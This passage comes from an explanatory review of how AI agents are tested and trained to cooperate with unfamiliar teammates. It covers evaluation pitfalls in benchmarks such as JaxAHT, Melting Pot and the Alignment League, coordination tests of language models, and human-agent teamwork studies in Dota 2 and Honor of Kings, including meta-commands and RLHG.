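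Tests with adaptive partners that followed simple hand-written rules also give the objection some support. In the matching game, ConventionPlay's large advantage over FCP almost disappeared, with ConventionPlay reaching 51% of the best possible score and FCP 49%. ConventionPlay remained well ahead in the other two tasks.

On the other hand, a population doesn't have to contain close copies of its future partners. FCP's agents played better with a model of human play than agents trained with such a model, even though FCP used no human data. However, that study used small kitchens with few ways to divide the work. Larger games offer many more, and separate self-play runs could easily all miss the same ones. For example, Tencent's ordinary self-play agents never took monsters from the enemy's side of the map early in the game, even with a line-up suited to it. An agent that practised only with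 partners like these would be unprepared for a human teammate who opened that way.

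## How is the ability to work with new teammates tested?

Researchers test how well an agent works with new teammates by putting it on a team with held-out teammates, which it never played with in training, and recording how well the team does. The result depends heavily on which teammates and opponents they choose, and on how many of the teammates are held out. Some of these choices make an agent look like a better teammate than it is.

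### Choosing the teammates

Agents produced by new runs of the same training method are easy test partners, because they tend to resemble the partners the tested agent trained with. In Hanabi, for example, Hu and colleagues' self-play agent did far better with such partners than with people.

A varied group of teammates makes a harder test. *ROTATE* (2025) used 9 to 13 test teammates for each task. Some were trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with different seeds and rewards, some were trained by BRDiv, an algorithm that looks for partners who each need a different response, and some were hand-written programs. The researchers then dropped candidates that added no variety to the cross-play scores. Without this step, near-copies would count several times in the average. For example, an agent that scores 10 with one kind of teammate and 2 with another averages 6 over one of each, but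 8.4 over four of the first kind and one of the second. Sriraman and colleagues built their test partners independently of any training population, and included stubborn ones that match the agent's action only if it belongs to a limited set.

Developers can also spoil a test by choosing the learning rate and other settings that score best with the test teammates, which in effect means training on those teammates. In *JaxAHT* (2026), a comparison of ad hoc teamwork methods, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and Google chose settings using a separate group of teammates that they used in neither training nor the final test.

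An agent can score well without cooperating if its teammate can do the whole job alone. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a version of Overcooked with four types of hand-written partner. In four of six kitchens, the trained agents earned 40 points with the most self-sufficient type, while an agent that acted at random earned 35 to 40.

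A team's win rate doesn't measure cooperation by itself, because a strong agent can win while ignoring its teammate, as may have happened in Capture the Flag. A tester can find out how much of a result comes from something other than cooperation by repeating the test with a random agent in place of the tested agent, and again with an equally skilled agent that has only ever played with one partner.

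### Opponents and the number of strangers

In a team game, the opponents have to stay the same while the teammates change, as the landlord did in the comparison of DouDizhu peasants. Weak opponents make poor coordination hard to detect. If a team wins 99% of games with familiar teammates and 98% with new ones, it may be coordinating much worse in the second case but still winning on individual skill. Poor coordination is also hard to detect when the opponents are new to each other, because they may coordinate just as badly. Testing against several fixed teams of different strengths reduces both risks.

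Tests also vary in the share of players who are strangers. DeepMind's Melting Pot is a collection of small multi-agent games with a standard method for testing agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a test scenario as a game the agents trained on, played with a "background population" of players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) distinguishes two modes. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, and the test checks whether they still cooperate when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the tested agent has to recognize their conventions and adapt to them.

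Either mode can make an agent seem better at cooperating than it is. Four copies of an agent may play well around one stranger without cooperating with that stranger, and four competent strangers may make up for one useless agent. An agent can also do well in one mode and poorly in the other. The research on POAM found that agents trained alone among strangers may fail to divide roles with copies of themselves. A thorough test of a five-player team would therefore replace one, two, three and four members in turn.

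Melting Pot's score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background players. Where players earn separate rewards, an agent could raise this score by taking what its new teammates needed. In a pure team game, everyone on a side gets the same reward, so excluding background teammates doesn't change the average.

### How well could the team have done?

A low score may mean that the agent cooperates badly or that its teammate is weak. To tell these apart, researchers compare the agent with the best possible partner for the same teammate. If *J*(*π*, *τ*) is the team's average score when an agent with policy *π* plays with teammate *τ*, the normalised score is

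*J*(agent, *τ*) / *J*(best partner for *τ*, *τ*).

If an agent scores 60 with a teammate, and that teammate's best partner would also score 60, the agent gets 100%. If the agent scores 100 and the best partner would score 200, it gets 50%.

Researchers usually don't know the best possible partner for a teammate, so they train a new agent with that teammate alone and use its score as an estimate of the best partner's score. If the estimate is too low, every other agent looks better than it should. With an estimate of 125 instead of the true 200, a score of 100 becomes 80% instead of 50%. In *JaxAHT*, agents trained with many different partners sometimes outscored the agent trained only with the teammate being tested. The researchers think that some teammates are hard to learn from alone, and that experience with others helps. They raised each estimate to the highest score that any agent had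 reached with that teammate, but a better partner may still exist. An estimate that is too low also gives its teammate more weight in the overall average, which can change which agent ranks first.

An average can hide failures. One of Jing and colleagues' agents averaged 12.5 points in a kitchen, but it never scored with two of the four types of partner and scored 10 and 40 with the others. Testers should therefore give the score for each type of teammate, or at least the lowest one. They should also train the agent several times, because reporting only the best run makes the method look better than it is. Playing more games with the same few teammates doesn't help much, because even 1,000 games with each of five partners only show how well the agent plays with those five. *JaxAHT* trained each method five times and gave 95% intervals that account for differences between teammates.

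### Rating individuals by random teams

Instead of testing one agent with a fixed set of partners, a league can put its entrants into random teams and rate each by how its teams do. Suppose four agents play in every possible pair:

| Pair | A and B | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A's average is (10 + 8 + 6)/3 = 8, B's is 6.7, C's is 5.3 and D's is 4. The ranking is fair here because each agent adds a fixed amount to any team it joins: 6 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D.

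Now suppose that C and D share a convention and score 12 together instead of 2. C's average rises to (8 + 6 + 12)/3 = 8.7, which moves it ahead of A into first place, and D's rises to 7.3, which moves it ahead of B. But C does no better than before with A or B, and B would still score much higher with A (10 points) than with C (6 points).

*The Alignment League Benchmark*, a public league run by the research lab Softmax, used random teams to find out which agents make good teammates. In its first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents captures and defends territory against automated opponents and receives a single shared score. No agent can do everything. Miners gather resources, aligners need those resources to capture junctions, and scramblers disrupt enemy junctions. Teammates can communicate only through their movements and emotes, such as a heart. This restriction makes conventions important,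 because the game doesn't define what a heart means.

The league's rating, which Softmax's *CoGames* calls "Value Over Replacement Policy", is the average score of teams that include the agent minus the average score of teams without it. In the example, A's rating starts at 8 − 4 = 4. When C and D begin to score 12 together, the average for teams without A rises to 7.3, so A's rating drops to 0.7 although A's own results have not changed. C's rating rises from −1.3 to 2.

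A league can limit this distortion by publishing the score of every pair, or by leaving out pairs that come from the same developer. Otherwise a developer could enter several near-copies of one agent and gain whenever they are paired. The league promoted agents that did well in a qualifying pool, and a later version of Softmax's *CoGames* describes tournaments that removed weak teams and policies stage by stage. Elimination may make the distortion worse, because the survivors are partly those that suited each other. Their scores in later rounds may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do with an outsider.

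PyPI's *cogames* (2026) lists the original software as retired and succeeded by Coworld. Softmax now runs leagues in several multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. Softmax's *Hanabi* describes a league for teams of four language-model players.

### What two recent benchmarks found

*JaxAHT* compares seven ways of producing training partners and three ways of learning to play with them. The tasks are two versions of a food-gathering game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers gave competing methods equal amounts of training and tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task.

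No method was best on every task. The three strongest, FCP, CoMeDi and ROTATE, each came first on at least one. ROTATE repeatedly creates a partner that the current agent handles badly and then trains the agent with it. FCP is one of the simplest methods, and researchers designed several of the others to correct its weaknesses, so its good results suggest that some earlier comparisons were uneven. Settings alone made a large difference to scores, so a new method can appear better than its rivals just because its developer tuned it more carefully.

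Two of the learning methods, LIAM and MeLIBA, build an explicit summary of what the partner is like. MeLIBA did much better than plain PPO in Overcooked, where partners need complementary roles, such as fetching onions and delivering dishes. Neither method helped in the food-gathering game, and both did much worse than PPO in Hanabi. The researchers suggest that a PPO agent with memory can already infer what it needs about a partner in these games, and that a separate modelling task hinders it. These results limit how far one can generalise from POAM, whose teammate predictions helped in StarCraft.

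Jing and colleagues' benchmark, ICRL4AHT, tests whether agents improve as they get to know a partner. The agents use in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network reads the record of its recent play and is supposed to adjust its behaviour without any change to its parameters. They trained on records of games with 80 learned partners, then played 100 rounds with each hand-written one. One set of tests used familiar kitchens and another used new kitchens. The three methods did no better, on the whole, than acting at random:

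| Average score | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO-Offline | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The scores stayed flat over the 100 rounds, so the agents were not learning about their partners. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative. In one familiar kitchen the first two methods averaged −7.9 and −15.9 points, while random actions averaged 0.

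The second set of tests changes both the kitchen and the partner, so a low score could mean that the agent can't work with the new partner or that it doesn't know how to cook in the new kitchen. Testing the agent with familiar partners in new kitchens would separate these two explanations.

### Counting who helps whom

Another approach is to measure directly how teammates help each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes each action in Overcooked by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes the second possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The pair is "constructive" if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players haven't just passed it back and forth.

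Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot study, to play with four kinds of agent, all trained with populations of partners. They played in two kitchens, one where the players are on opposite sides of a counter and have to cooperate, and another where either player can make soup alone.

| Agent | Score, cooperation optional | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored | Score, cooperation required | Constructive pairs | Offers ignored |
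|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Where cooperation was required, teams whose members helped each other more also scored more, with a correlation of 0.81. Where it was optional, the correlation was only 0.19, and the agents ignored most of the help that people offered. When a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter, two of the four agents never used one, and their teams scored nothing. Teams can also get the same score with very different amounts of cooperation. When COLE and HSP each played with a copy of themselves in the optional kitchen, both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive pairs and HSP had 1.8.

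The measure can overcount offers because it includes anything a player puts down that the other could use, and people sometimes put things down for other reasons. It also misses help that involves no object, such as stepping out of a partner's way or leaving a pot for them to fill. More help doesn't always raise task scores, either. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive pairs to the training of three of the methods, the agents helped each other more, which is good for a partner who wants to work together, but their task scores stayed about the same.

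The measure would be difficult to apply to Dota 2, because much of the help there is useful but not essential. A hero who stuns an enemy makes a teammate's attack more likely to succeed, but the teammate could have attacked anyway. A method that detects only actions that make a teammate's action possible would miss this kind of help.

### Language models as partners

Two tests of language models are designed to separate individual ability from teamwork. In one, from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), two models have to find a way through a small maze. Each gets a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps show the whole maze. The models can chat freely but must agree on every move. If the shortest route has 8 steps and they stop 2 steps from the goal, they score 6/8, or 0.75.

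Each of the 32 models also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. In the second condition, the model had to combine the same information as the pair, but without a partner. Nearly all the models did significantly worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one failed game, the first copy of Grok 3 gave coordinates as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. Neither copy checked which convention the other was using.

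When two different models worked together, their results depended on which spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example from Davidson and colleagues, o3 opened by defining its coordinates and starting point, but partly copied its partner's vaguer style when it went second. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models. A test that always lets the same partner speak first can therefore make an agent look better or worse than it is. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better, but comparing how models perform alone and together is just as useful for newer ones.

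*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer task. In its game, Alem, three players explore, gather materials, build and fight creatures. Some tasks need several players to act at the same moment, and others need one player to finish what another has started. The game scores these separately from solo tasks. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available points for solo tasks but 4.2% for coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% for solo tasks and 17.5% for coordination, matching the coordination score of agents trained in the game for a billion steps.

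Most of the models' coordination depended on messages. Without them, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while their solo scores changed much less. The models had not trained in the game or with each other, so they had no shared conventions to use instead.

Tessera and colleagues also formed six teams of different models and compared each team's scores with the average its members achieved when teamed with copies of themselves. Coordination scores were lower in all six mixed teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while solo scores were 1.1 points higher. They suggest that the models may have had trouble aligning their conventions, plans or actions.

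Differences in ability alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a task needs all three players, and three models independently do their part 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Teams of three copies of one model succeed 73%, 22% and 3% of the time, an average of 32%, but the mixed team succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16% of the time. If the task needs only one player to succeed, teams of copies average 86% and the mixed team succeeds 97% of the time. A mixed team can therefore do worse on joint tasks and better on solo ones even if its members' expectations never clash. Mixing models of equal ability would better test whether expectations clash.

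### Tests with opponents

Most of these tests have no opponents:

| Test | New teammates | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| *JaxAHT* | Hand-written, learned and based on human play | None |
| ICRL4AHT | Hand-written | None |
| *Who is Helping Whom?* | People, models of people and a scripted partner | None |
| *The Collaboration Gap* | Other language models | None |
| Alem | Other language models | Creatures controlled by the game |
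| Alignment League | Other entrants' agents | Automated |
| Melting Pot | Background populations | Other players, in some games |

Opponents can exploit poor coordination as well as make a task harder. A misunderstanding over an onion in Overcooked wastes a few seconds, but in Dota 2, if two heroes attack a tower and the other three stay away, a good opposing team can kill the two and then destroy one of their team's towers. Opponents can also target a hero who is out of step with the others, or read a signal meant for a teammate. The automated opponents in Alem and the Alignment League put some pressure on a team, but they are no substitute for a trained team that exploits the other team's mistakes.

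Capture the Flag comes closer to testing how agents work with new teammates, since its agents faced other learned agents, but its teams were small and its games were short. For a game like Dota 2, testers would need to put one to four heroes controlled by separately trained systems into an existing team and play full matches against fixed opponents.

Testing agents with new teammates takes many games because there are so many possible teams. Ten agents can form 45 pairs but 252 teams of five. Playing each team against ten opposing teams would take 2,520 match-ups, without varying the heroes or repeating any games. Testers would have to sample teams at random and play enough games to tell a good teammate from one that happened to be drawn with partners who shared its conventions.

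## What changes when the teammate is a human player?

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, but its agents could play on a team with people. OpenAI (2019) was surprised at how well this worked. It had considered holding a match with mixed teams at the 2018 world championship, but assumed the agents would need special training first.

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played against two others, Capitalist and ODPixel, with three agents on each team. Sheever said that one agent had given its life for hers, and that "he believed in me". The agents' reward may explain this more simply. With full team spirit, the penalty of 1 for a death is spread over five heroes, so each hero loses 0.2 whether it or a teammate dies. This reward favors dying to save a teammate who is worth more to the team at that moment, whether a human or an agent controls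 that teammate.

The public could also play alongside OpenAI Five in the Arena event. According to Statt, in *Get destroyed by OpenAI's masterful Dota 2 bots this weekend*, one or more people could join its agents against a full team of five agents. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* counts 18,689 participants in cooperative mode and 15,019 in competitive mode. OpenAI's total, which Engadget reproduces, is 30,937 players, so if the counts are consistent, at least 2,771 people tried both modes. GamesBeat's total of 39,356 doesn't fit these figures, because it is more than the two modes combined.

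The evidence that the agents were good teammates is mostly testimony. OpenAI's testers said they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun. The reporter who wrote *OpenAI's Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* tried the cooperative mode at the event and lost badly. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a win rate for the cooperative games in Arena, and Berner and colleagues discuss only the competitive ones. During the event, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, opened a Reddit question session, where another member said they had not fully researched how the agents behaved with people. The team planned to cover the cooperative games in a later analysis.

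The agents could be expected to have some success with a human teammate, because they saw that teammate's position, health and attacks just as they saw another agent's, and could adjust several times a second. But the person, not a copy of the network, chooses that hero's actions. OpenAI must therefore have either left the hero out of the cross-hero pool or run a copy that processed the hero's observations without controlling it, and the agents did not train under either arrangement.

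Even if a win rate had been published, it would have reflected both cooperation and individual skill, as in Capture the Flag. Tencent later separated the two better in Honor of Kings by putting the same people on teams with different kinds of agent.

### Commands that people and agents share

Gao and colleagues considered training agents with a varied population of partners, but judged that this would take too much computing in a game as large as Honor of Kings. Their 2023 system instead lets people and agents tell each other what they plan to do. It uses "meta-commands", each of which has three parts:

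- a place, which is one of 144 cells on the map;
- an event, such as killing the dragon;
- a time limit, which they set at 20 seconds because players complete about 80% of such plans within that time.

The system turns people's minimap signals into commands that the agents can read, and the agents' commands into signals that people can see. It doesn't handle voice or text.

Each agent uses three networks:

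1. The first proposes commands. It learned from recorded games by the top 1% of players, with the player's location and activity 20 seconds later as the correct answer.
2. The second carries out a command. It started as a copy of Tencent's 2020 self-play agent, and training added a reward for getting closer to the chosen place, much like the reward for macro-goals.
3. The third, the selector, chooses which command to follow from the agent's own and those of its teammates.

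The second network's training shows why an agent shouldn't obey every command. When Gao and colleagues increased the reward for reaching the chosen place, the agents completed more commands, eventually nearly all of them. But they lost many more games, because some commands were bad and could get a hero killed. The researchers settled on a reward that led agents to complete 82% of commands, about the same as people, while still winning about half their games against the best existing agents.

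The selector learned by self-play which commands were worth following. In training, each agent had an 80% chance of sending a command every 20 seconds. The selector's reward for following one was

*r*(on the way) + 2 × *r*(after arriving),

and it also took account of rewards from later commands. The second part counts double because going to the dragon is pointless if the team doesn't kill it. Suppose a nearby hero would earn 1 on its way to the dragon and 3 once there, for a total of 7. Clearing the top lane would earn it 3 on the way and 1 there, for a total of 5, so it should go to the dragon. A hero farther away might arrive too late to earn anything at the dragon, so for that hero the top lane would be better. Two agents can therefore respond differently to the same call, and both can be right.

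Gao and colleagues first tested the system without people. They had teams of agents play 600 matches against the 2020 agent:

| How agents chose a command | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Always followed their own | 49.2% |
| Picked one at random | 18.5% |
| Picked the nearest | 39.5% |
| Used the selector | 57.8% |

These agents benefited from messages only when they could judge which ones to follow. Following a teammate at random was far worse than ignoring teammates altogether.

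### Silent agents beside people

Gao and colleagues then recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, and those in the top 1% also played in teams with two or three people. There were three kinds of agents. Silent agents sent no commands and followed only their own, a second kind followed commands at random, and a third used the selector. Participants didn't know which kind they were playing with. The opponents were always five silent agents.

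The researchers also made the agents slower, increasing their total delay from 193 to 320 milliseconds, so that their abilities would be closer to those of a strong player. Agents could not send commands to each other in these matches, so any benefit from communication had to come from messages between agents and people. The teams' win rates were:

| Agents | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
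|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Following random commands | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Using the selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

A team of five silent agents would win about 50% of games against the same opponents. Replacing one agent with a top player lowered this to 42%, and replacing one with a weaker player lowered it to 23%. Part of each drop comes from people playing their heroes less well than the agents do, and part may come from poorer coordination with the agents. Comparing the kinds of agent is more informative because the players' skill is held constant. Teams with the selector had win rates 10 to 14 percentage points higher than teams with silent agents.

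The silent agents chose destinations with the network that had learned from human games, so they had roughly human habits on the map. They still did worse than agents that could exchange signals with their human teammates. Human-like habits help teammates predict each other in typical situations, but when two plans are both reasonable, a signal can also settle which one to follow.

The number of games limits what any single gap in win rate can show. If participants divided their 20 matches evenly among the three kinds of agent, each win rate for teams with one person comes from about 100 games. Chance could explain the gap between 42% and 54%, but is less likely to explain an advantage in all four columns. The experiment also doesn't show which direction of communication mattered, because agents with the selector listened to people and sent them useful suggestions, while silent agents did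 neither. Testing some agents that could only listen and others that could only send would separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that communication mattered in both directions, from people to agents and from agents to people. Agents with the selector followed 73% of commands from top players and 61% of those from weaker players. People followed 73% to 79% of these agents' commands, about the same share as they followed from each other, but only 36% to 41% of commands from the agents that chose at random. Some of these responses may be coincidences, since a teammate may already have been heading where the command directed.

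The way the agents chose their suggestions probably helped. Every 20 seconds, the system picked one human teammate, used the selector to estimate how valuable each agent's command would be from that person's position, and sent only the one with the highest estimate. The person therefore received one suggestion suited to their situation instead of four competing ones. But the selector estimated value using the rewards it was trained to maximize, which might not match what the person wanted.

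**The players' ratings show that they didn't want obedience for its own sake.** After each match, they rated their teammates from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect):

| Agents | Response to commands, top-30% / top-1% players | Overall preference, top-30% / top-1% players |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.7 / 2.5 |
| Following random commands | 2.7 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| Using the selector | 4.0 / 4.1 | 4.3 / 4.5 |

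Players rated agents that followed commands at random slightly higher than silent agents for their responses, but much lower overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that players care about collaboration, but care more about winning. The selector improved both collaboration and the chances of winning.

### Rewarding an agent for helping

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied what players want besides winning. They asked 30 experienced players to choose up to five goals from a list of eight, with the option of adding others. More players chose a high MVP score (the game's rating of a player's performance) than chose winning. The other most popular goals were taking part in team fights, "highlights" such as killing two or more enemies in quick succession, and collecting resources.

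A human player's goals can conflict with those of an agent teammate. For example, the person may want to kill a monster that gives its killer a temporary advantage, when the agent would use that advantage better. The agent helps the team by taking the monster, but the person loses something they wanted. The usual self-play reward doesn't penalize the agent for that loss unless it affects the match.

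The obvious remedy of adding the person's reward to the agent's also rewards the agent for much that people achieve by themselves. Suppose a strong player kills two enemies while an agent follows behind and does nothing. If the agent receives the player's reward, training makes it more likely to follow, even though the player didn't need it there. This is the credit assignment problem again, between a person and an agent.

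Gao and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), tries to reward only the agent's contribution. It has two stages. First, ordinary agents play with a model of a human player, and a network learns how much reward the person can expect in each situation without special help. This estimate is the baseline. In the second stage, the agents learn to improve on it. The human gain is

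gain = the person's actual reward − the baseline.

Another network learns the average gain in similar situations, counting only cases where the gain is positive. The agent's score for helping is the actual gain minus this average.

For example, suppose the person can expect a reward of 4 with ordinary agents, and an agent tries each of four actions equally often. The first two have gains of 3 and 1, so the average positive gain is 2.

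| Agent's action | Person's reward | Gain | Gain minus average positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the person in a fight | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaves a small monster for the person | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Follows the person without helping | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Takes a monster the person needed | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The agent gets no credit for the 4 the person earned while it followed uselessly. Averaging only the positive gains also sets a higher standard. An average over all four actions would be 0.75, and the small favour would count slightly for the agent instead of against it.

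The agent's training then combines this score with its usual advantage *A*, which measures how well the action served the team:

*A* + 2 × (gain − average positive gain).

If protecting the person has an advantage of −1 because the agent gives up some gold, the total is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so the agent still learns to do it. If protecting the person hurts the team so much that the advantage falls below −2, the total is negative and the agent learns to avoid it.

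The paper's text describes leaving out cases with zero or negative gain when training the agent's policy, but its detailed algorithm leaves them out only when estimating the average positive gain. If policy training left out the last two rows, the small favour would count against the agent while following uselessly would not, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to encourage.

The baseline also can't fully explain why RLHG works better than adding the person's reward directly. Gao and colleagues' direct version already subtracts the person's average reward with the current agents. As with COMA, the choice of baseline affects how noisy learning is, but not which actions it favours on average. The improvement may therefore come from less noise, from the limits PPO puts on each update, or from ignoring unhelpful actions. Gao and colleagues don't test these explanations separately.

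### What the helpful agents did

Gao and colleagues trained their agents with JueWu-SL, which Ye and colleagues had trained on human games, in place of a human teammate. JueWu-SL joined the agents in half of the training games. In the other half, the agents played only with each other so that they would stay good at winning. JueWu-SL plays at about the level of the top 1% of human players, so the agents had little practice with ordinary players.

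In 10,000 simulated games with each kind of agent, both the direct method and RLHG helped JueWu-SL achieve the four personal goals. But the direct method's agents, which received JueWu-SL's reward directly, followed their teammate around for the entire game and won far fewer matches. The researchers judged these agents too weak to test with people. RLHG's agents also followed JueWu-SL more than ordinary agents did, but usually for a useful reason, and their win rate fell only slightly.

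The test with people again had 15 players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. Each played 20 matches alongside four agents, either all ordinary or all trained with RLHG, and wasn't told which. The opponents were four ordinary agents and JueWu-SL. The agents had the same 320-millisecond delay as before.

| Result | Top 1%, ordinary agents | Top 1%, RLHG agents | Top 30%, ordinary agents | Top 30%, RLHG agents |
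|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per game | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall rating of the agents | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players in the top 30% did better on all four personal goals with RLHG agents than players in the top 1% did with ordinary ones. Players also rated their gaming experience on a scale where 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. Ordinary agents seemed about as enjoyable as human teammates to the top 1% and less enjoyable to the top 30%, while both groups rated RLHG agents above human teammates. These ratings rely on players' memories of human teammates, since nobody played with other people in the test.

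The effect on winning is less certain. The win rates are consistent with about 150 games for each group with each kind of agent, and chance could explain drops of four or five points in samples of that size. But the win rate also dropped slightly in the simulated games, so helping probably does lower it.

The instructions may have influenced the ratings. The researchers told participants that their agent teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, so some players may have been disappointed when ordinary agents didn't. But the researchers also told participants to win as often as possible and paid them $5 per game plus $2 per win, and the players still preferred the RLHG agents.

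Their comments help explain why. One top player said the RLHG agent often helped with what they wanted to do, "and this feeling is amazing". Others said the ordinary agents rarely paid attention to how they played, or left them feeling isolated. In one example, an ordinary agent competed with a participant for a monster, while an RLHG agent in the same situation left the monster for the participant.

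Players in the top 30% also rated the ordinary agents' behaviour only 2.03 out of 5 for reasonableness, although these agents were much stronger players. A move can be good for the team and still look unreasonable to a teammate who doesn't know its purpose. The RLHG agents got 3.60, perhaps because a person can easily see the point of an action that helps them.

### Winning or serving the person

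People who design game partners disagree about what an agent should aim for. An agent that aims to win as often as possible should take a monster whenever it can make better use of it than its teammate, while one that aims to serve the person should sometimes leave the monster and accept a lower chance of winning. Gao and colleagues (2024) argue for serving the person, and say that agents trained only to win can dominate the collaboration and make it worse for people. They cite an earlier study in which players enjoyed a game more when the AI companion acted like a sidekick. Sam Altman of OpenAI also told Statt that AI working with people should help them "have more fun and more impact", though OpenAI Five's training rewarded only success in the match.

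In the first Honor of Kings experiment, players preferred silent agents to agents that followed commands at random and lost more often. In the second, they preferred helpful agents even though these won slightly less often. The size of the drop in win rate may explain why the ratings differ. Following commands at random lowered the win rate by 14 or 18 percentage points compared with silent agents, while RLHG lowered it by about 4 or 5. The randomly obedient agents also offered players little benefit, since their responses seldom made sense.

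The RLHG results give a rough measure of the trade-off between wins and highlights. Among the top players, the win rate fell by 5.3 points and highlights rose by 0.34 per game. A player who cares only about wins and highlights should therefore choose the RLHG agents if they value one highlight at more than about 0.16 of a win (0.053/0.34). For the other group, the threshold is about 0.11 (0.04/0.38). A player who cares only about winning should choose the ordinary agents, assuming the drop in wins is real.

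Gao and colleagues added a switch that makes the agent help the human player only when it estimates that the team is doing better than a set threshold. Otherwise, the agent concentrates on winning. In simulated games, raising the threshold increased the win rate and reduced the help. They suggest setting the threshold to suit the player's preference, but they didn't let participants choose it. Letting them choose would have been a good test of how much winning people are willing to give up for more help.

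Because the switch makes the agent help only when its team is ahead, weaker players get the least personal help in games that are going badly, when they may want it most. A player could lower the threshold, but might then lose even more often.

A more basic limitation is that RLHG agents pursue the same four goals for every player. Gao and colleagues chose these goals by adding up votes, and say their work doesn't try to infer what people want. Someone practising a support hero may want to protect a teammate and leave the kills to them, so an agent that tries to give this player more highlights would be helping with the wrong thing. Meta-commands let a player express wishes during the match only about where to go, and the agent still decides whether to follow them based on its own expected reward. Neither experiment tested an agent that used a player's signals to work out which of their goals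 to support.

Serving several people on one team would be harder still. If two players want the same monster, an agent that leaves it for one of them disappoints the other. This problem didn't arise in RLHG's tests because each team had one person and four agents. For a team of three people and two agents, a designer would have to decide how much weight to give each person's goals, and whether a better player's goals should get more. Agents using the meta-command selector already followed top players more often than weaker ones. That may be the best policy for winning, but a weaker player might reasonably want their calls followed just as often.
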